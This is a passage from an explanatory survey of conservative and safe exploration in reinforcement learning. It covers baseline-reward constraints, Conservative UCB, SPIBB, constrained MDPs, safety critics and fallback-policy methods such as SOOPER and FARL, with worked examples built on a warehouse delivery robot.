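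Before fine-tuning, HiP3 runs each policy in the pool once on the new task and keeps the best five. At every online step, a bandit algorithm called LinUCB predicts the immediate reward of using each policy in the current state, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the policy with the highest total. Only that policy then learns, from both real experience and experience simulated by the model. Since LinUCB learns from immediate rewards, it can favour a policy that gets more reward now but leads to less later. HiP3 relies on the policies' own training to account for later rewards.

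The main tests covered three simulated robots with four datasets each, and five runs per case.

| Method | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| HiP3 | 88.6 | 77.3 |
| MBPO, trained from scratch with a model | 71.9 | 59.4 |
| Cal-QL | 65.7 | 44.3 |
| AWAC | 59.6 | 44.9 |

HiP3 had the highest final score on 7 of the 12 original tasks and 9 of the 12 changed ones. On the three original tasks where the data included expert behaviour, it averaged 93, below Cal-QL at 105 and AWAC at 107. On six tasks with even larger changes, HiP3 averaged 66.1, ahead of WSRL at 52.9.

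Keeping several policies seems to help. A version of HiP3 with only one policy scored lower on all 12 changed tasks. In another comparison on four changed tasks, HiP3 averaged 82.1, while five policies trained with fixed weights averaged 62.6. HiP3 kept switching between policies during fine-tuning, and its most-used policy controlled the robot for only 42% of the steps on average.

The trial runs can take up to 500 steps for each of the 100 policies, or 50,000 in total. The researchers don't count these steps in the budget of 100,000, which makes the comparison with other methods less even. The trials also let every policy in the pool control the robot, including the worst. Ranking the policies from the logs instead avoids the trials, and on four changed tasks it lowered the average score only from 82.1 to 78.4.

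HiP3 has no regret bound, because its only theorem concerns the offline training. It also has no exploration budget, so LinUCB can pick an optimistic policy no matter how much the robot has already lost. On four original tasks, HiP3's score fell by an average of 7.9 points early in fine-tuning, compared with 3.4 for Cal-QL. On the changed versions of those tasks, HiP3's score fell by 12.7 points and Cal-QL's by 13.4.

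## Can the agent be held near the reference policy at every stage?

With OTO, a robot may use up the whole run's allowance in its first few deliveries. A baseline constraint prevents this because it applies after every round. If μ₀ is the reference policy's expected reward per round, the constraint requires that for every t,

total expected reward after t rounds ≥ (1 − α) × t × μ₀

The operator chooses α, the largest fraction of the reference policy's reward that they are willing to lose. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a company that suspects its website could earn more but needs its daily revenue to keep running. The company can't be more than 10% down on what the existing website would have earned at any point, even if the experiment would eventually pay for itself.

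### Nine safe trips for one risky one

Suppose the old controller earns 0.50 per trip and α is 0.1. The floor then rises by 0.45 per trip, so each trip with the old controller adds 0.05 to a surplus, which Wu and colleagues call the budget. A trip by an untried route might earn nothing and use up 0.45 of the budget, so the robot has to make nine trips with the old controller first. If the tenth trip earns nothing, the total is 4.5, which equals the floor after ten trips.

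Wu and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called Conservative UCB. In each round, it calculates what the budget would be after taking the action UCB would choose, valuing every action except the reference one at its lower confidence bound. If the budget would stay at or above zero, the agent takes UCB's action. Otherwise it takes the reference action.

Suppose the only alternative is the main corridor, where trips average exactly 0.80. With the width formula used for the packing stations (K = 3, δ = 0.01), the robot needs the following numbers of ordinary trips.

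| Corridor trips so far | Lower bound for the corridor | Ordinary trips needed before the next corridor trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 18 |
| 4 | 0 | 45 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 49 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 41 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 12 |
| 24 | 0.46 | 0 |

The third column counts all ordinary trips since the start, so the robot never needs more than 49. As the lower bound rises, it also applies to the earlier corridor trips, which frees part of the budget they used. The real numbers are higher because the margins must be wider to hold at every round.

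A poor alternative takes much longer. If the only other route is the yard, worth 0.30, the robot needs 72 trips to rule it out and 505 ordinary trips to offset them. If it had known the yard's true value, 216 ordinary trips would have been enough, so more than half of the waiting comes from uncertainty about that value rather than from losses.

Logs can shorten the wait. At the packing stations, the old controller averaged 0.598 per delivery, and the ten records for station C gave a lower bound of 0.27, so the robot could try C after five ordinary deliveries instead of nine.

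With probability at least 1 − δ, Conservative UCB satisfies the constraint at every round, and its regret against the best action after n rounds is at most on the order of

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀)

where K is now the number of alternatives and L grows logarithmically with n. Ordinary UCB has only the first term. A simpler algorithm, BudgetFirst, saves enough for the worst possible exploration before it tries anything. With four alternatives and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this exploration could cost 200, so BudgetFirst would start with 200/0.05 = 4,000 reference actions. If the best action is 0.1 better, that start costs 400, while the extra term for Conservative UCB is 80.

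Wu and colleagues simulated a reference action worth 0.5, one alternative worth 0.6 and three worth 0.4. With α = 0.1, Conservative UCB's average regret eventually came close to UCB's. Unbalanced MOSS also had low regret but broke the constraint in early rounds, because its guarantee covers only the final total.

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to choices whose rewards depend on known features, such as which advertisement to show to which customer. The reference reward can then change from round to round. The paper's algorithm, CLUCB, tries a new action only if total reward would stay above the floor even under the worst reward parameters that fit the data. This caution adds at most a constant amount of regret, however long the agent runs.

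In simulations with 100 actions and four features, where the reference policy always took the tenth-best action, CLUCB never broke the constraint. The unconstrained version broke it in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when α was small. Kazerouni and colleagues assume that the operator knows the reference policy's rewards, but they also analyse a version that learns them, whose regret grows at the same rate with a larger constant.

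### When one trip affects the next

When actions change the state, following the reference policy can shrink the budget, whereas in a bandit the reference action always adds to it. Suppose an experiment leaves the robot with a nearly flat battery. The old controller (the reference policy) takes over, but it earns only 0.20 per trip until the robot has recharged. The floor still rises by 0.45 per trip, so the budget shrinks by 0.25 each time.

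*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) examines several ways to restate the constraint for such tasks. The most natural is to require that, at every step, the agent's actual rewards so far total at least 1 − α times what the reference policy would have received. No algorithm can guarantee this, because luck affects both totals and even the best policy can have a bad first trip. Allowing for luck would require a margin that grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the constraint would keep loosening.

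*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) guarantees a floor on the rewards actually received, but for bandits whose reference action always gives the same known reward. Nine rewards of 0.50 are then certain to make up for a tenth round with no reward, whereas a controller whose trips vary doesn't provide that certainty.

Averaging over luck raises another difficulty. An agent's choices depend on what has happened to it, so its expected total is an average over every way its learning could have gone. The agent sees only one of these. Garcelon and colleagues therefore take the policies the agent has actually run as given, and average only over what those policies might have earned. If every episode has the same length and starts from the same state, the constraint after k episodes becomes

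sum of V(agent in episode j) for j = 1 to k ≥ (1 − α) × k × V(reference)

The algorithm is then much like Conservative UCB, with whole policies in place of single actions:

1. Use the data to build a set of environments that could plausibly be the real one.
2. Find the policy with the highest value in the most favourable of these environments.
3. Estimate the value of this policy, and of the exploratory policies already run, under unfavourable assumptions.
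4. If the total, including the reference policy's known value for its own episodes, meets the floor, run the new policy for a whole episode. Otherwise run the reference policy.

With high probability, the constraint holds after every episode, and the number of episodes spent on the reference policy grows only logarithmically.

The problem is harder if nothing resets the robot between trips. The algorithm for this case, CUCRL2, must allow for any loss from starting each policy in whatever state the robot is in, and must estimate in advance how long the policy will run. It may have to follow the reference policy for a number of steps that grows with the square root of the total number of steps. The proof assumes that the robot can eventually get from any state to any other, whatever policy it follows, so it doesn't cover a robot that can break down for good, one of the accidents an operator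 would most like to prevent.

Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on a simulated shop that can stock six items and reorders every month. The reference rule earned 0.565 per step and the best possible rule earned 0.603. In runs of 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 satisfied the constraint throughout for every α they tried. The unconstrained algorithm often violated the constraint during the first 15,000 steps, but it learned faster. With a smaller α, CUCRL2 followed the reference rule for longer.

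### A floor under every episode

All these constraints apply to totals, so an agent can build up a surplus that allows a long series of failures. After 900 trips with the old controller, the robot's surplus is 45, enough for 100 trips in a row that earn nothing. Once it has learned to use the corridor, its surplus grows by 0.35 per trip, and 900 trips would allow 700 complete failures.

Some constraints therefore apply to each round or episode separately. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every action's expected reward to be at least (1 − α) times that of the reference action in the same round. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the value of the agent's policy is at least γ in every episode. The tolerance,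 κ, is the reference policy's value minus γ.

Savings are useless under this rule, so the agent has to explore in small doses by mixing a new policy with the reference policy. Li and colleagues propose two ways of mixing. In EpsMix, the agent chooses at random between the two policies at the start of each episode. It sets the probability p of choosing the new policy so that

p × (lower bound for the new policy) + (1 − p) × (lower bound for the reference policy) = γ

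Suppose the lower bound for the old controller is 0.50 and the floor is 0.45. If the new policy might earn nothing, p is 0.1, so the robot tries it at random on an average of one trip in ten. The constraint on totals would allow the same rate, but only after nine ordinary trips for each trial. If the lower bound for the new policy rises to 0.20, p rises to 1/6. If it reaches 0.45, the robot can use the new policy on every trip.

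StepMix instead mixes the policies within an episode. Each candidate plan follows the reference policy for the first few steps and the new policy for the rest. StepMix finds the earliest switch whose lower bound meets the floor, then mixes that plan with the one that switches a step earlier. For example, suppose a trip has three steps, the floor is 0.45, and the lower bounds are 0.50 for never switching, 0.48 for switching after two steps, 0.40 for switching after one and 0.10 for using the new policy throughout. The robot uses the old controller for the first step and the new policy for the third. At the second step, it uses the new policy with probability 0.375, which brings the lower bound down to 0.45.

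In simulated tasks with five states, five actions and three steps per episode, neither method violated the floor in any setting tested. An unconstrained algorithm, BPI-UCBVI, violated it in early episodes. A higher floor delayed learning, while a better reference policy helped throughout. On a smaller task, Li and colleagues compared their methods with two algorithms designed for more general constraints. DOPE began exploring sooner but had much higher regret, and OptPess-LP never left the reference policy.

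An operator who has only logs can still use StepMix, because the agent can first extract a reference policy from them by pessimistic value iteration. This takes on the order of H⁵SA/κ̄² logged episodes, where κ̄ is half the gap between the logging policy's value and the floor, so halving the gap requires four times as many episodes. In the experiments, agents with 8,000 logged episodes started higher and learned faster than agents with 5,000, but the larger set also came from a better policy, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of quantity.

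The constraint sets a floor on the expected reward of every episode, so the actual reward in a single episode can still fall below it. Li and colleagues suggest that such a floor could keep a robot from damaging itself while it learns to walk, but the constraint is too weak to guarantee that. EpsMix chooses a policy at random for each episode, and only the average over that choice has to meet the floor, so even the expected reward of the chosen policy may be below it.

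### The price of the constraint

How much learning must an agent give up to satisfy a floor? Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, derive a minimum for constraints on the running total. Suppose that in the worst case, m exploratory episodes cost at least ξ√m in total relative to the best policy, where ξ depends on the size of the task. Let Δ₀ be the reference policy's own shortfall. The floor lies Δ₀ + αμ₀ below the best policy in each episode, so the exploratory episodes fall below the floor by

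ξ√m − m(Δ₀ + αμ₀)

This rises at first, then falls as the agent learns. Its maximum is ξ²/(4(Δ₀ + αμ₀)). The reference policy has to cover that amount at a rate of αμ₀ per episode, and each of its episodes costs Δ₀ in regret. For a bandit with A actions, ξ² is proportional to A, so the minimum extra regret is on the order of

AΔ₀ / (αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀))

The table uses A = 3 and μ₀ = 0.5, and ignores constants.

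| α | Reference policy's shortfall | Reference actions needed | Extra regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 171 | 51 |
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 1,967 | 590 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 40,000 | 400 |

The agent loses more reward under a tighter floor, but it loses little in each round of waiting if the reference policy is nearly optimal. The total loss doesn't depend on how long the agent runs, so it becomes negligible over a long enough deployment.

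In tasks with several steps, the extra regret from the constraint is larger by a factor of SH³, where S is the number of states, H is the number of steps and rewards are at most 1 per step. With 100 states, 20 actions, five steps, a reference value of 2.5, a shortfall of 1 and α = 0.1, the minimum is on the order of 800,000 episodes with the reference policy. The ordinary regret from learning, √(H³SAT) after T episodes with A actions, doesn't exceed this extra regret until about 2.6 million episodes. The extra regret is constant in theory, but it can still amount to more episodes than a robot could run in its lifetime.

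Yang and colleagues also give algorithms that match their lower bounds, up to logarithmic factors, for bandits and for tasks with countable states and actions. StepMix satisfies a stricter constraint, a floor on every episode rather than on the total. Its regret bound has the same main term, but the extra term contains 1/κ² where the lower bound has 1/(κ(κ + Δ₀)). With κ = 0.05 and Δ₀ = 0.30, 1/κ² is seven times as large. StepMix's bound also includes a term proportional to S/κ. Nobody has shown whether a floor on every episode necessarily leads to more regret than a floor on the total.

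### Neural networks and continuous tasks

The algorithms for tasks with several steps rely on a table of states and actions, which a real robot doesn't have. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, avoid the table by estimating a new policy's value directly from past episodes. Their method, COPTIMIST, uses importance sampling, which gives an episode more weight if the new policy would have been more likely to produce it. COPTIMIST then checks the running total of the pessimistic estimates against the floor, as before.

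An episode's weight is normally the product of one ratio per step, and this product can become enormous. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely to take each recorded action, the weight is about 6 after ten steps and about 6 × 10²³ after 300. COPTIMIST caps the weights, which adds some bias but makes the estimates steadier. In their experiments, Daoudi and colleagues also drew a policy's parameters at random once per episode, so each weight depended on a single draw instead of hundreds of actions.

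With high probability, COPTIMIST satisfies the constraint after every episode, provided that the policies it considers overlap enough for past episodes to be informative. In a small grid world, neither COPTIMIST nor the table-based algorithm of Garcelon and colleagues ever broke the constraint, and the table-based algorithm learned with less regret. Unlike that algorithm, COPTIMIST also works on continuous tasks. On one where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, it stayed above the floor and did almost as well as the unconstrained version. However, the floor was only half the reference policy's return, and the researchers had to limit the confidence margins to 20 because larger margins made the agent so cautious that it needed more than 5,000 iterations.

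Daoudi and colleagues then replaced importance sampling with neural networks that learn each policy's Q-function from stored data. They trained several networks on different parts of the data and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. On a pole-balancing task, the agent stayed very close to the reference policy early on and still reached the maximum reward. On simulated running and hopping robots, with α = 0.2, it satisfied the constraint most of the time. To satisfy it completely, the researchers had to set a stricter floor than they wanted, because the networks still overestimated some values. These results are averages over three runs, and the guarantee does not cover the version that uses neural networks.

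### Testing a policy before using it

An operator can also keep the old controller running and replace it only when a new policy passes a test. In the algorithm from *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), the user chooses a performance floor and an error rate δ. The algorithm returns either a new policy or "No Solution Found", and the probability that it returns a policy below the floor is at most δ.

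Testing many policies on the same data would make it likely that one passes by chance. Testing even two could raise the error rate to 2δ. The algorithm therefore uses a fifth of the recorded episodes to choose a single candidate and the rest to test it. It computes a lower bound on the candidate's value by importance sampling, and the candidate passes if the bound is at least the floor.

Suppose a route always earns 0.60, the floor is 0.50, δ is 0.05, and the candidate always takes this route. The test needs about 450 trips if the old controller took the route half the time, and about 3,300 if it took the route one time in ten. A shortage of relevant data makes "No Solution Found" more likely, but doesn't make the test less safe.

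Thomas and colleagues also offer two tests that need less data but rely on approximations. The strict test is so cautious that it made no errors in 100,000 simulated trials with a permitted error rate of 5%. The error rate of a bootstrap test, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, stayed around 5% whatever the sample size, but it can exceed the permitted rate in other cases. All three tests assume that the environment stays the same, so a policy that passes on last year's logs may fail in a rearranged warehouse.

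Repeated testing weakens the guarantee. The original paper put the chance of at least one error over k rounds of testing at no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With weekly tests at δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 1 after 20 weeks and no longer guarantees anything. Keeping the total chance of error at 5% over a year would require a δ of about 0.001 for each weekly test, which would take more data.

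### Copying the reference policy where data are few

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) presents SPIBB, a method that changes the reference policy only where there are enough data. The designer sets a minimum count, N. For any action recorded fewer than N times in a state, the new policy keeps the reference policy's probability. It gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those recorded at least N times.

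With N = 50 at the packing stations, only C has too few records. The robot keeps sending 1% of its deliveries there and moves B's share to A, because A has a higher average than B. If the averages are right, its expected reward rises from 0.598 to 0.602. With N = 5, it would send everything to C, which has the highest average, based on just ten deliveries.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is worse than the reference policy by at most a small amount ζ. N must be large enough to make the result safe but small enough to allow improvement. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) uses N = 10 in its experiments as the best compromise. At the packing stations, the confidence margin for ten deliveries was 0.53, more than half the range of possible rewards, so good results at that setting would be weak evidence about the guarantee.

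That paper also describes a variant of SPIBB that can lower the probability of a rarely recorded action if it looks bad, but can never raise it. If C's ten deliveries had averaged 0.20, the original method would still send 1% of deliveries there, while the variant would send none. The variant did better in experiments, but the safety proof covers only the original.

SPIBB doesn't explore, so it gathers evidence about rare actions no faster than the reference policy would. If C is used for 1% of deliveries, its count will take about 4,000 more deliveries to reach 50. If the old controller had never used C, SPIBB would keep C's probability at zero.

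## What if the reward does not measure the harm?

A floor on reward doesn't stop the robot from brushing past workers at full speed, so the operator also needs a limit on a separate safety cost.

Suppose a sensor adds one unit of cost for every second in which the robot moves faster than walking pace within a metre of a person. Researchers call a task with such a second signal a constrained Markov decision process. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

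expected total cost per episode ≤ d

where d is the budget. With a budget of 10, a policy that earns 0.90 at a cost of 14 doesn't qualify, but one that earns 0.75 at a cost of 8 does.

The designer could instead multiply the cost by a weight and subtract it from the reward. At a weight of 0.01 the faster policy scores higher, and at 0.03 the safer one does. The right weight depends on the rewards and costs of policies that nobody has tried yet. Primal-dual methods, a standard approach, therefore adjust the weight during training, raising it while the agent is over the cost limit. The agent may exceed the limit many times before the weight settles.

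### Overestimating the danger

A cautious agent underestimates reward, but it has to overestimate cost, because the dangerous error is to think an action safer than it is. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, build such an agent by reversing the sign of the conservative term in CQL. Their cost is 1 for a catastrophic failure, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise, so the expected total cost is the probability of failure. The safety critic is a Q-function for this cost. With a table of values, one update gives

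new Q_cost(s, a) = target + α × ( π(a|s) / π_data(a|s) − 1 )

Suppose the wide and narrow aisles both have a target of 0.02, but the narrow one makes up 1% of the data, while the learned policy takes it 80% of the time. If α is 0.001, the estimated risk rises to 0.099 for the narrow aisle and falls slightly, to 0.019, for the wide one. As with CQL, the estimate is conservative for the policy as a whole, where it overstates the risk, but not for every action.

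Before each step, the agent draws an action from its policy and takes it only if the estimated risk is below a threshold. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times, and if nothing passes, it takes the least risky action it has found. The method also limits how far each update can move the policy. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the chance of failure after every update is at most

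χ + sampling error − overestimation/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γε/(1 − γ)²

Here χ is the permitted chance of failure, δ is the limit on policy change, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the most that the new policy's choice of action is expected to change the risk in any state. The last term can be very large. If γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, keeping the term to 0.01 requires a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, which would barely let the policy change. A larger δ works only if the critic overestimates the risk by enough to compensate.

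On simulated tasks that included a walking four-legged robot and an arm pushing a block that could topple, the method cut failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, at similar reward. But agents still failed quite a few times even with χ set to zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training. An agent that starts without any examples of failure has to fail a few times before it can recognise failure. And if every action it draws looks dangerous, it has no safe policy to turn to.

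### Handing control to the prior policy

An operator with a cautious reference policy can hand control to it when the risk gets too high. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, do this with the algorithm SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL). They call the reference policy the "prior policy" and obtain it from offline data or a simulator.

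SOOPER learns a model of the environment that predicts the next state and gives an error bar for each prediction. Any environment that has stayed within the error bars so far counts as plausible. Ideally, the algorithm would calculate what the prior policy would cost in the worst plausible environment, but searching through all of them is too hard. Instead, it uses the model's average prediction and adds a penalty for uncertainty:

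Q_cost(s, a) = expected sum of [ cost + λ × σ ], taking a now and following the prior policy afterwards

where σ is the model's uncertainty at each step and λ is a weight. The sum is at least as large as the worst plausible cost if λ is large enough.

At every step, the learned policy proposes an action, and SOOPER adds this estimate to the cost already accumulated. If the total is below the budget, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy takes over. The table shows two steps of a trip with a budget of 10, ignoring discounting.

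| Proposed action | Cost spent | Predicted cost | Total | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the loading bay | 5 | 4.2 | 9.2 | Learned policy |
| Enter the narrow aisle | 6 | 5 | 11 | Prior policy |

The first prediction is 1 unit for passing the bay plus 3.2 for letting the prior policy finish the trip. After passing the bay, the robot has used 6 units and proposes the narrow aisle, which would bring the total to 11. The prior policy takes over and finishes by its usual route, which adds about 3.2 units and brings the total to about 9.2. The switch works because SOOPER checked, one step earlier, that the prior policy could still finish within the budget.

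### Optimism in simulation

The learned policy trains on simulated trips inside the model, where mistakes are harmless. A simulated trip ends as soon as the real robot would have to hand control to the prior policy, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would earn from there. Suppose that estimate is 0.40 at the junction. The narrow aisle would otherwise earn 0.80, but taking it triggers the switch, so it counts as 0.40. The main corridor stays within the budget and is worth 0.60, so the agent learns to take it. Training needs no separate constraint, so ordinary reinforcement learning methods will work.

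SOOPER also adds a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, and the data collected there can make more actions permissible. Suppose the predicted cost of 5 for the narrow aisle consists of 3.6 expected units and 1.4 for uncertainty. A robot that has accumulated only 4 units may enter, because the total is 9. If the data it collects reduce the uncertainty part to 0.2, a robot that has accumulated 6 units may enter too, for a total of 9.8. Earlier methods often had a separate exploration phase, in which the agent ignored reward and could perform arbitrarily badly.

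### The two theorems

Wendl and colleagues' first theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost is within the budget in every episode. The second limits the regret against the best policy that respects the budget. After N episodes, it is at most on the order of

Γ^(7/2) × √N

where Γ, the information gain, measures how much the data could reveal about the environment. For very smooth dynamics, Γ grows only as a power of log N, so average regret shrinks towards zero. If Γ grew as fast as N^(1/7), the bound would grow in proportion to N and guarantee nothing.

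The bound describes a trend but is too loose to use as a limit. Even if Γ were log N and all constants were 1, the bound would exceed N until N reached about two billion episodes. One of the hidden constants contains exp(D²/2σₐ²), where D is the range of possible actions and σₐ is the randomness of the prior policy. For a steering command between −1 and 1 and a σₐ of 0.2, that factor is about 5 × 10²¹.

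The safety proof has a gap when outcomes are random. Suppose the robot's first action has no cost and leads to an empty hall or a crowded one with equal probability. The prior policy can finish from the empty hall at a cost of 2, but from the crowded one even the safest policy has a cost of 16. The average is 9, so the action passes the test. If the hall is crowded, the prior policy takes over and the total cost is 16. If it is empty, SOOPER calculates that finishing would add only 2, and allows the learned policy to take risks that bring the total up to 9.9. The expected cost is then (16 + 9.9)/2 = 12.95, which is over budget even though every prediction was exactly right.

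The proof limits the cost of a trip with a handover to the average predicted one step earlier. But handovers tend to follow bad luck, so these trips cost more on average than predicted. The proof also assumes that the prior policy keeps control once it takes over, while the published rule repeats the test at every step. The example has two possible outcomes instead of the Gaussian noise in the theorem, but continuous noise can cause the same problem if it changes the remaining cost enough.

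A stricter rule would close the gap. The first action left 1 unit of the budget unused, so the robot could have a total allowance of 3 in the empty hall and 17 in the crowded one, for an average of 10. The problem also disappears if outcomes are nearly certain, and a large penalty for uncertainty may leave enough margin to cover it in practice.

### When the prior policy is not safe enough

Both theorems assume that the prior policy stays within the budget in every environment that was plausible at the start, and that the real environment is one of them. If engineers set their simulator's error bars using tests on a dry floor, a wet floor may lie outside those error bars, and the robot may skid into someone after the old controller takes over.

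Logs can show how much harm the old controller does when it drives the whole trip, but they are much less useful for estimating the harm it would do if it took over halfway down an aisle it had never entered. That estimate comes from the model, so the fallback is only as reliable as the model's error bars in unfamiliar places.

The regret theorem also assumes that, from any state, the prior policy accumulates no more cost than the best policy. Slow driving can break this assumption, for instance if the cost rises with every second spent near people. Suppose finishing from the packing hall adds 7 units of cost under the prior policy and 2 under the best policy. The robot then can't enter the hall after accumulating more than 3 units, though under the best policy it could enter with almost 8. Wendl and colleagues note that SOOPER will then find only the best policy among those that always leave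 the prior policy able to finish within the budget.

The theory behind the error bars assumes Gaussian noise and dynamics with a known smoothness bound. In practice, SOOPER trains several neural networks and uses their disagreement as σ. Networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong, particularly about something absent from the data.

The theoretical λ is also too large to be practical. It is about 5,900 with a discount factor of 0.99, four state variables, a noise level of 0.1, a maximum cost of 1 per step and error bars of 2σ. An uncertainty of 0.001 at a single step would use more than half of a budget of 10. Wendl and colleagues tried several values of λ in a task where a cart has to swing up a pole. Larger values consistently kept the cost within the budget without much loss of reward, though smaller ones gave higher rewards.

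### Simulated tasks and a race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car. They compared it with two standard methods for constrained tasks and with SAILR, which also hands over to a backup policy. They trained the prior policies in a simulator with slightly different physics, then started every method from the same prior policy. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout learning on all five tasks. On each task, it earned at least as much reward as any other method that also stayed within the budget.

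Each of these results is an average over 128 trips, so they don't show that every trip stayed within the budget. SOOPER also worked under conditions the theory doesn't cover, such as random disturbances of up to 0.25 on commands that ranged from −1 to 1.

In another test, the researchers collected 2 million transitions from a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without entering hazard zones or knocking into vases. They trained a cautious policy on these offline data alone and used it as the prior policy. SOOPER then improved on this policy, stayed within the budget, and outperformed the other methods.

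The prior policy can speed up learning as well as take over in an emergency. In a version of the task with a smaller goal, Wendl and colleagues compared a prior policy trained on the larger goal with a backup that only applied the brakes. Both kept the cost within the budget, but the robot learned faster with the trained policy. Agents trained from scratch didn't master the task within 200 episodes with either backup.

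In the last tests, a real remote-controlled car with a prior policy from a simulator had to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward and stayed within the budget throughout. It also improved safely on a prior policy trained on 25,000 transitions from the real car, about ten minutes of driving. The cost of hitting a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so the budget could allow a gentle bump. That is reasonable for tyres, but the same cost would be a poor measure of harm to a person.

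### Learning when to hand over

SOOPER predicts the cost of the rest of the trip, whereas FARL, the method in *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), looks only a few steps ahead. FARL is meant to prevent failures that a person would have to fix, such as a robot arm breaking an object or pushing it out of reach. It learns from three sets of demonstrations: successful attempts at the task, recoveries from near-failures, and failures.

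The first set trains the task policy, and the second trains a recovery policy. A world model learns from the successes and failures to predict the risk over the next few steps. If the predicted risk of the task policy's proposed action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action instead. Only the task policy keeps learning online. Li and colleagues freeze the recovery policy and the world model because failures are too rare to provide enough new training data.

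In four simulated tasks, FARL had 43.6% fewer episodes with failures than Uni-O4, the same learning algorithm without this protection. The table gives the average number of these episodes in a million steps of online learning. It also gives the results when Li and colleagues replaced the world model with a simple risk estimate, or the recovery policy with a planner.

| Task | FARL | Simple risk estimate | Planner |
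|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a puck within a boundary | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Kicking a ball within a boundary | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Pushing a fragile object round a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Pushing an object round a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

Both parts helped on every task, most of all with the rolling ball. But 3,393 failures in a million steps is about one every 295 steps. At five steps per second, the speed of Li and colleagues' real robot, a robot with that failure rate would break something about once a minute.

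The experiments on the real robot arm covered three tasks, with 50 episodes each: pushing a fragile object round a wall, pushing an object while a person moved an obstacle, and kicking a ball on uneven turf. FARL reduced failures by 73.1% on average compared with Uni-O4. Each failing step counts as a failure, so one long collision may count several times. FARL's final return was clearly higher on the task with the moving obstacle, slightly higher with the ball and slightly lower with the fragile object.

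The failure counts exclude the failures used as training data. For the real tasks, people steered the arm into failures by remote control, which took 10 to 20 minutes per task. This is acceptable when an object is only assumed to be fragile, but nobody can collect demonstrations of a warehouse robot injuring workers.

Li and colleagues also prove that replacing risky actions with recovery actions improves the reward, assuming that safe actions are better for the task on average. This assumption is plausible when a broken object ends the task, but false for a robot that saves time by driving close to people. The theorem doesn't bound the number of failures in either case.

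### Choosing what to count

A budget protects people only from harm that someone has included in the cost. The old controller may avoid dangers that its engineers never wrote down, such as driving under a loose shelf. But the recorded cost determines when the old controller takes over, and until then the learned policy can drive under the shelf any number of times.

Designers can ask people to compare recorded trips and learn a cost from their answers. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, warn that the usual method can make an unsafe policy look safe, because comparisons show which trip was worse but not by how much. If four trips have true costs of 0, 1, 2 and 100, learned costs of 0, 1, 2 and 3 rank them perfectly but lower the average from 25.75 to 1.5. Safety costs often include such extreme values because one accident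 leads to others. Their remedy pushes the learned costs of unsafe trips further above the limit, which raises the average, but the designer still has to choose how far to push.

### Within budget on average

Even with a perfect measure of cost, a limit on the average can permit very bad episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives the example of a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. The average cost of 10 is well within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget.

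*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that a limit that applies only from the start of an episode can also allow a policy to behave unacceptably after certain events. It proposes that the constraint hold again from every point the agent can reach. In the two-hall example, no policy could meet a budget of 10 from the crowded hall, so the robot would have to avoid any action that might lead there.

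Other constraints target the bad episodes directly. Conditional value at risk is the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst 10%. In the example with 100 episodes, this average is 100, so a limit of 25 would rule the policy out. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that keeping the average cost of the worst 10% below a limit also ensures that at most 10% of episodes exceed that limit.

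A budget can also limit the probability of harm if the designer chooses the costs carefully. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an episode with T + 1 steps and a permitted probability of harm δ. Each unsafe step costs 1 − δ/(T + 1), and each safe step costs −δ/(T + 1). The total cost of the episode is therefore the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If the expected total is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, so the probability of having any unsafe step is also at most δ.

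### A single irreversible event

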